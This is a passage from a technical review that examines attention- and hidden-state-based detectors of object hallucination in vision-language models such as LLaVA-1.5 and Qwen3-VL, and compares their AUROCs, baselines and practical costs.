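The other rows complicate the two-stage account. Raising attention in layers 0–4 achieved almost 80% of the reduction with about a third as many layers, although these come before the middle layers, where, according to Jiang and colleagues, the model mainly processes visual information. Raising attention in layers 19–26, where the model supposedly uses the image to choose a word, hardly changed anything, so more weight there evidently didn't give the image more influence.

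The experiment shows that attention in the early and middle layers can affect hallucination, but not that the weak attention seen before hallucinated words caused them. Chan and colleagues similarly object that researchers throughout this line of work assume a shortage of attention to the image without measuring it, then treat any success as confirmation. They also point out that raising attention to the image necessarily reduces the influence of everything else.

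Adding the same amount b to the score of every image token changes VAR to

$$VAR' = \frac{e^b \, VAR}{e^b \, VAR + 1 - VAR}$$

With b = 1, a VAR of 0.12 rises to 0.27. Every other token loses 17% of its attention, whether it is a sink, part of the instruction or a word of the caption. Any of these losses could have caused the improvement.

Jiang and colleagues' formula also shifts attention between patches. Because it uses absolute values, it adds 2 to the score of a patch that scores −4 in every head, but only 0.5 to the score of a patch that scores 1. So the boost can be largest for patches that got little attention from any head.

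Zhong and colleagues' results make it even harder to conclude that LLaVA pays too little attention to the image just because raising that attention reduces hallucinations. They raised attention to the generated text in the same model and also cut hallucinations substantially. By the same reasoning, LLaVA would pay too little attention to both the image and its own text. This is possible under Chan and colleagues' hypothesis that useless attention to the tokens before the image takes attention away from both.

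They tested it on LLaVA-1.5-7B with yes/no questions, to which the model says yes far too often. In the last eight layers, they took all the attention away from the tokens before the image and divided it between the image and the question in proportion to what each already had. A head with 0.70 on those tokens, 0.20 on the image and 0.10 on the question would end up with 0.67 on the image and 0.33 on the question. On HallusionBench, a set of questions that includes optical illusions, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 53.3%. When they removed the attention without redistributing it, accuracy was only 45.7%.

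They then moved attention to one part of the input at a time. Moving it all to the question raised accuracy to 58.0%, while moving it all to the image gave 51.5%. Moving attention from the question to the image gave only 47.2%. Results on four other benchmarks mostly followed the same order. This is good evidence that, at least for yes/no answers, adding attention to the image isn't the only way to improve the model and may not be the best.

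But their reasoning is open to the same objection as the work they criticise. They define attention to the image or the question as insufficient if raising it improves performance, which again treats success as proof of a shortage. There is also a simpler explanation for much of the success. On a benchmark with equal numbers of yes and no answers, the accuracy a and the share r of yes answers determine how often the model says yes in each case:

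$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{yes is right}) = r + a - 0.5 \qquad P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no is right}) = r - a + 0.5$$

Applying this to the version that divides the attention between image and question gives the following rates. The last column converts them to an AUROC, assuming normal distributions with equal variance.

| Benchmark | Says yes when yes is right | Says yes when no is right | Implied AUROC |
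|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalBench | 96% → 83% | 75% → 51% | 77% → 74% |
| Winoground | 99% → 83% | 92% → 68% | 72% → 64% |
| MME | 71% → 52% | 13% → 6% | 88% → 87% |
| POPE, adversarial | 90% → 81% | 26% → 10% | 92% → 93% |

The model answered yes less often in every case, but it barely improved at distinguishing questions where yes was correct from those where no was. Accuracy rose on NaturalBench and Winoground, where the model had been answering yes far too often, and on adversarial POPE. On MME, where it had already been answering no too often, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 72.8%. Chan and colleagues attribute this pattern to whether a question needs fine detail, but a general shift towards "no" would produce much the same pattern.

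Their results also don't transfer directly to captions. They changed only the last eight layers and found that such changes affect yes/no answers much more than other output. Jiang and colleagues saw no benefit for captions from raising attention in layers 27–31.

The one-to-one transfers in layers 5–18 would be worth repeating on captions to test whether too little attention to the image causes invented objects. If it does, moving attention from the start token to the image should reduce invented objects more than moving the same amount to the generated words. If both reduce them equally, the reduction probably comes from taking attention away from the start token.

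## How well the detectors work against other signals, and on other models and tasks

A detector can be useful even if attention weights don't reveal what caused a word, as long as it ranks object words better than simpler signals do. AUROCs from different papers are poor evidence of that because the captions, labels and object words differ. For example, SVAR's AUROC on LLaVA-1.5-7B has ranged from 74% to 90%. Comparisons that one team ran on the same data are better evidence.

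### Attention against output probabilities

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues ran six training-free detectors on the same object words. Negative log-likelihood flags a word as a possible hallucination if the model gave it a low probability, and entropy does so if the model spread its probability over many words. Internal confidence and GLSim use hidden states. GLSim compares the hidden state of the object word with those of the image, globally and locally. The table gives the detectors' AUROCs.

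| Model and dataset | Negative log-likelihood | Entropy | GLSim | Internal confidence | SVAR | PAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO | 56.5% | 71.7% | 64.1% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 84.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, VOC | 64.0% | 64.3% | 69.4% | 64.6% | 82.9% | 85.1% |
| MiniGPT-4, COCO | 62.1% | 69.8% | 63.6% | 76.4% | 88.0% | 85.6% |
| MiniGPT-4, VOC | 73.0% | 62.9% | 62.0% | 67.7% | 84.5% | 85.4% |
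| Shikra, COCO | 54.3% | 71.4% | 67.8% | 76.0% | 71.9% | 84.5% |
| Shikra, VOC | 63.1% | 64.4% | 66.6% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 85.3% |
| Average | 62.2% | 67.4% | 65.6% | 71.9% | 80.3% | 85.0% |

On all six combinations of model and dataset, PAS beats every detector that doesn't use attention, and SVAR does so on five. PAS's advantage over SVAR comes almost entirely from Shikra. On the other two models, PAS averages 85.1% and SVAR 84.2%. SVAR also has the best score in the table on MiniGPT-4's COCO captions.

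The attention-based detectors also do about as well on Pascal VOC as on COCO. PAS averages 84.8% on COCO and 85.3% on VOC, and SVAR averages 80.5% and 80.1%, while internal confidence drops from 75.8% to 67.9%. This is good evidence that the attention signal isn't specific to COCO's images or its 80 categories. But both datasets contain everyday photographs, and the models got the same request for a detailed description, so hallucinated objects probably came late in both sets of captions, and a detector that only tracked an object's position in the caption would also score about the same on both.

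This table doesn't include position as a baseline. In Chen and colleagues' test, position alone reached 83.4% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, far above any result for output probabilities here, so beating entropy by 13 points is less impressive than it looks.

In the same experiments, SVAR's performance depends on the choice of layers. Averaging attention to the image over all layers, instead of the recommended middle layers, lowers the AUROC on COCO from 81.5% to 75.0% for LLaVA but raises it slightly for the other two models, from 88.0% to 88.7% for MiniGPT-4 and from 71.9% to 72.4% for Shikra. Layer 0 alone does better than the recommended range for LLaVA and Shikra, so the middle layers are evidently not the best ones for a plain sum of attention in every model.

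### Why SVAR scores 74%, 85% or 90%

Papers use the name SVAR both for a plain sum of attention to the image and for trained classifiers that take that attention as input. The published figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO are easier to understand side by side.

| Source | What the detector is | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Plain sum, layers 5–18 | 74% |
| Hoang-Xuan and colleagues | Plain sum | 81.5% |
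| Nguyen and colleagues, main comparison | Trained network | 75% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, supplement | Trained network | 85.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Trained network on 448 separate heads | 90.2% |

Training explains the difference between Jiang and colleagues' two figures, because both come from the same model and the same kind of data. It doesn't explain the other differences. Two teams' results for the plain sum differ by more than 7 points, perhaps because the teams collected object words differently.

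The two figures from Nguyen and colleagues are harder to reconcile. They describe only one version of SVAR, a network with one hidden layer of 248 units, but report an AUROC on LLaVA-1.5 of 75% in the main comparison and 85.1% in the supplement. The F1 falls from 76% to about 69%. On Qwen2.5-VL, the AUROC rises from 68% to 88%. They don't explain the differences. The inputs, the test sets or the training may have differed, so we shouldn't compare figures across the two tables.

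The supplement shows what the patch-level scores, ADS and CGC, add to SVAR. ADS measures how scattered attention is, and CGC measures how closely the object word's hidden state matches the best patches.

| AUROC of a trained network on | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAR | 85.1% | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| SVAR and CGC | 87.7% | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| SVAR and ADS | 89.0% | 89.1% | 88.0% |
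| SVAR, CGC and ADS | 89.4% | 90.3% | 89.5% |

Adding both scores improves results on all three models, by 2.4 to 4.3 points. Adding CGC alone clearly helps only on LLaVA-1.5 and slightly hurts on Qwen2.5-VL. With 400 test images, a one-point change could easily be due to chance. The gain from ADS is more consistent, which supports the view that the location of attention provides information that its amount doesn't.

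It's less clear that SVAR adds anything to the patch-level scores. In the main comparison, a network that used only ADS and CGC reached an AUROC of 86% on LLaVA-1.5 and 93% on each of the other two models. If the two tables were comparable, adding SVAR would have raised the AUROC on LLaVA-1.5 and lowered it by about 3 points on the others. More information shouldn't make a well-trained network that much worse, so this is another sign that the tables come from different tests.

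The main comparison also contradicts Hoang-Xuan and colleagues on whether attention works better than hidden states. In the main comparison, the detector ProjectAway scores 85% on LLaVA-1.5, 10 points above SVAR. In Hoang-Xuan and colleagues' table, internal confidence, which comes from the same paper as ProjectAway, scores 6 points below SVAR. Which signal works better apparently depends on the captions, the labels and the implementation.

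The labels may matter most. Nguyen and colleagues write that GPT-4o was given the image when it labelled the object words, but the prompt they print contains only COCO's object list, the human captions and the model's description. GPT-4o's task is to find every object in the description that appears in neither the list nor the captions. One example marks "meat" as hallucinated on this basis alone. COCO has no fireplace category, so if GPT-4o followed this rule without the image, a plainly visible fireplace would count as hallucinated unless a caption mentioned it. The detectors would then partly be predicting which objects people leave out of captions, and those are often small or in the background.

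### HaloProbe's 93.5%

HaloProbe combines the attention of individual heads with position, repetition and the model's confidence. It has the highest AUROC on LLaVA-1.5 of the detectors discussed so far, at 93.5%. Zohrabi and colleagues compare it with four other detectors, but took those detectors' results from earlier papers. They argue that the comparison is fair because all the images come from COCO.

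For three of the four, this can't be right. The results for EAZY, internal confidence and an uncertainty score come from the 200 images that Che and colleagues chose because they made LLaVA hallucinate. From the accuracy, precision and recall in the table, we can work out the share of real objects in each test. If π is that share, a the accuracy, P the precision and R the recall, with real objects as the positive class, then

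$$1 - a = \pi \left[ (1 - R) + R \, \frac{1 - P}{P} \right]$$

The first term in the brackets counts real objects that the detector wrongly flags, and the second counts hallucinated objects that it misses. For EAZY this gives π ≈ 0.54, and for HaloProbe π ≈ 0.84, so a classifier that labels every object real would be 54% accurate on EAZY's images and 84% accurate on HaloProbe's. EAZY's accuracy of 79% is 25 points above this baseline, while HaloProbe's 90% is only 6 points above its own. Neither the accuracies nor these margins show which detector is better.

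The fourth competitor is Jiang and colleagues' trained network, with an AUROC of 90.2%. This comparison is closer because both teams used ordinary COCO images. The table also compares the two detectors' recall, but the figures measure different things. The network caught 72% of hallucinated tokens, while HaloProbe recognised 96% of real tokens.

We can also use the formula to convert HaloProbe's results so that hallucinated objects are the positive class. The last three columns are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

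| Model | AUROC | F1, real objects positive | Hallucinated tokens caught | Warnings that are right | F1, hallucinated objects positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 93.5% | 94.1% | 61% | 74% | 67% |
| Shikra | 91.8% | 94.4% | 53% | 68% | 60% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 93.6% | 95.0% | 57% | 69% | 63% |

HaloProbe therefore misses about four in ten hallucinated tokens at the threshold used for these figures. A different threshold would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. HaloProbe is still a strong detector judging by its AUROC, but its F1 of 94% overstates how well it finds hallucinations.

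Zohrabi and colleagues also ran a better comparison than the one with other teams' results. They trained the main network on the natural data, without balancing it and without a separate estimate based on position and repetition. This version's AUROC on ordinary captions was 92.2%, only 1.3 points below the full method's, so most of HaloProbe's success at ranking words comes from its detailed inputs. The three measures of the model's confidence contribute little, since the AUROC is still 92.9% without them.

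### Hidden states on short answers

A hidden state contains all the information a position has gathered up to that layer, while attention weights only show which positions the layer drew on. We might therefore expect hidden states to predict errors better. Mann and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, mostly using short answers to questions about pictures.

Neither the entropy of attention nor the number of separate attended regions was correlated with correct answers on 3,090 questions. Both measures are computed from attention weights averaged over heads and answer tokens and then divided by their total. A classifier trained on eleven such features was right only 52–55% of the time. The hidden-state probes were linear classifiers, and Mann and colleagues used validation data to choose the layer for each model. The table shows AUROCs for predicting whether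 an answer is correct on adversarial POPE questions.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and number of attended regions | 50.3% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
| Entropy of the output probabilities | 50.2% | 52.1% | 50.8% |
| Probability of the answer | 54.1% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| Agreement among 10 sampled answers | 78.2% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| Probe on one hidden state | 95.6% | 73.8% | 97.1% |

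Attention sharpness doesn't help detect hallucinations here, while the probe works very well on two of the three models. The probe's exact figures are uncertain. If the test set was a fifth of the 1,000 questions, as the described split implies, Qwen2-VL gave only about 25 wrong answers in it, so the standard error is roughly 2 points.

Mann and colleagues also trained a larger network on LLaVA's attention in all 32 layers. It reached 72.5%, 23 points below the hidden-state probe's 95.6%, and they treat this gap as a finding in its own right. But the two results may not be comparable. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the attention network, which takes one value for each of the 576 patches in each layer, or 18,432 in all. The table that reports the 72.5% doesn't name a dataset, and it gives only 62.0% for a linear probe on the last hidden state.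 The 95.6% probe on LLaVA also used the last layer (layer 31, counting from 0). The two hidden-state results can hardly come from the same test, so we don't know which one to compare with the 72.5%.

The two papers report the same study. They share a first author and several other authors, a code repository, the three models and nearly all the figures, so they count as one piece of evidence. Their differences are a reason for caution. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, the probe results on LLaVA-Bench, a set of 90 open-ended questions, are identical to those on POPE to three decimal places for all three models. In the other paper, PaliGemma scores 83.4% on LLaVA-Bench and 73.8% on POPE. The identical figures look like a copying error.

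On other questions, a probe on the hidden states also doesn't always predict correctness better than the probability of the answer. On VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, the probability did better for PaliGemma (89.2% to 79.5%) and Qwen2-VL (89.2% to 77.8%). On TextVQA, where the model has to read text in the picture, the probe did better for Qwen2-VL and worse for PaliGemma. For LLaVA, the probe did better on both sets.

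We can conclude little about SVAR or PAS from these results. The entropy and the number of regions are computed after dividing attention by its total, so they don't reflect the amount of attention, which is what SVAR measures. Averaging over heads also removes the differences between heads that made Jiang and colleagues' network so much better than their sum. The questions differ too. Judging by the sizes of the question sets, about two thirds of the 3,090 questions were about counting or spatial relations. To count chairs, a model should attend to several separate regions, so scattered attention isn't a bad sign. On POPE, many errors are objects that the model missed, which can't happen with an object word in a caption.

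The evidence that hidden states are better than attention is much weaker for object words in captions. ADS and CGC did about equally well when Nguyen and colleagues tested them separately. But CGC reduces each layer's hidden states to one similarity, so a probe on the full hidden state might do better. The most useful comparison would be between such a probe and a network that uses all the attention heads, both trained on the same captions.

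### From captions to yes/no questions

PAS can't work on a one-word answer. It adds up attention to the words the model has already generated, and there are none before the first word, so every answer gets a score of 0. The lookback ratio is always 1 for the same reason. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested only descriptions and left question answering to later work.

SVAR can be computed for a yes-or-no answer, but it did badly when Nguyen and colleagues tested it on LLaVA-1.5's answers to POPE. Its AUROC was 37%, well below the 50% expected by chance. DHCP, the trained detector that uses the full attention pattern, reached 69%, ProjectAway 70%, and ADS and CGC together 75%. The test set had 3,339 correct answers and 217 wrong ones. LLaVA's usual error rate on POPE is about twice as high, so they probably used only yes answers, in which case every error was an invented object.

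A trained classifier shouldn't rank worse than chance. SVAR's F1 for wrong answers was 25%, while flagging every answer would give about 11%, so it seems to have found some of them. If the sign of the score was reversed when the AUROC was calculated, the correct value would be 63%. Either value is much lower than SVAR's results on captions.

Zohrabi and colleagues adapted HaloProbe to POPE by replacing the caption features with the model's answer, and used its output to choose the final answer. On COCO images, this raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 86.8% to 90.7%. The recall of its yes answers rose from 78.7% to 88.1%, but their precision fell from 94.0% to 93.0%. On an even split of questions about present and absent objects, these figures imply that the model wrongly answered yes for about 5.0% of absent objects before the correction and 6.6% after it. On GQA and A-OKVQA, two other sources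 of images, HaloProbe reduced both missed and invented objects.

It also raised accuracy on AMBER, a hallucination benchmark, from 75.1% to 88.1% for questions about attributes and from 67.4% to 81.2% for questions about relations. The approach can therefore work beyond objects, but it needed new features for these questions, so the results don't show that a detector trained on captions would work on them unchanged.

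### Newer models

Most of the comparisons so far use models from 2023 to 2025. For Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, Zohrabi and colleagues report how well HaloProbe helps correct captions, but not its AUROC. The table shows the results when GPT-5 used HaloProbe's marks to edit captions generated by choosing the most likely words.

| Model | CHAIR<sub>s</sub> before | CHAIR<sub>s</sub> after | Relative reduction |
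|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6% | 17.6% | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.8% | 12.2% | 51% |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.6% | 16.6% | 47% |

The method reduces hallucination by a smaller proportion on the newer models, perhaps because their remaining hallucinations are harder to detect. Their captions lose few correct objects. If F1 and CHAIR<sub>i</sub> use the same counts, Qwen3-VL's captions mentioned about 63% of the objects in the picture before the correction and 61% after it, while InternVL3.5's share stayed at about 63%.

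Other teams have tested detection directly on these models. HALMES scored above 90% on both, but on data in which position was unusually informative. In Chen and colleagues' test on Qwen3-VL, SVAR scored 5.4 points higher than position alone. This is more convincing evidence that attention still carries a signal in newer models, because it includes a baseline.

A trained detector usually has to be retrained for each model. HaloProbe's network for LLaVA-1.5 takes four values from each of 1,024 attention heads, but Qwen3-VL-8B has 1,152 heads, so its input is the wrong size for that network. When Hu and colleagues trained a detector on either Qwen3-VL or InternVL3.5 and tested it on the other, its AUROC fell to between 80% and 86%. New images can be just as difficult for a detector. DHCP's F1 dropped from 84% to 44% on GQA. SVAR and PAS have no learned weights, but their thresholds still depend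 on the model.

### What it takes to run a detector

Training a detector requires labelled object words from the model it will monitor. Zohrabi and colleagues trained on half of 5,000 COCO images, and Nguyen and colleagues trained on 90% of 4,000. COCO's annotations make these labels easy to produce for everyday photographs, but somebody would have to check descriptions of medical scans or engineering drawings by hand. SVAR and PAS need far fewer labels, but some are still needed to choose a threshold and check the layers on a new model.

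The extra computation is small. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues measured the graphics memory needed to run LLaVA-1.5-7B with each detector. Entropy, which uses only the output, needed 16 GB. SVAR and PAS each needed 18 GB, GLSim needed 19 GB, and internal confidence needed 30 GB.

These figures apply only if the software keeps the attention weights. Fast attention code such as FlashAttention computes them in small blocks and discards them, because storing them takes more and more memory as the input grows. Storing the weights of LLaVA's 1,024 heads for all pairs of positions, at two bytes per weight, would take about 1 GB with 576 image tokens, 40 other input tokens and 100 generated ones. It would take about 50 GB with 5,000 tokens, which a high-resolution image can require.

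A detector doesn't need most of these weights. One object token has one row of weights per head, about 1.5 MB in the first example, and the software can recompute that row from the token's query and the stored keys. Detectors that only need a sum don't even require the individual weights. Attention code returns a weighted sum of value vectors, so we can run it a second time with a value of 1 for each image token and 0 for every other token:

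$$\sum_j A_{ij} v_j = \sum_{j \in image} A_{ij} = VAR$$

Setting the value to 1 for the generated words instead gives the sum that PAS uses. This works with fast code but requires modifying the software that runs the model. Detectors that measure how attention spreads over the image, such as ADS, still need the separate weights.

Some models also use attention designs in which a token can't attend to everything before it. If each token can attend only to the last thousand tokens, later tokens in a long answer can't attend to the image, and VAR is 0 there for both real and hallucinated objects. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for such designs.

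Customers usually can't run these detectors on closed models, because a company that offers a model only through an online service usually returns the text and sometimes output probabilities, but no attention weights or hidden states. The company could run a detector itself. Customers can still sample several answers and check whether they agree. In Mann and colleagues' tests, this predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 78–81%, but took ten times as much computation as one answer. Customers could also give the image and the closed model's caption to an open model, and run a detector on the open model's attention. However, that attention would show how a different model processes the caption, and none of the studies discussed here tests whether it reveals the closed model's hallucinations.
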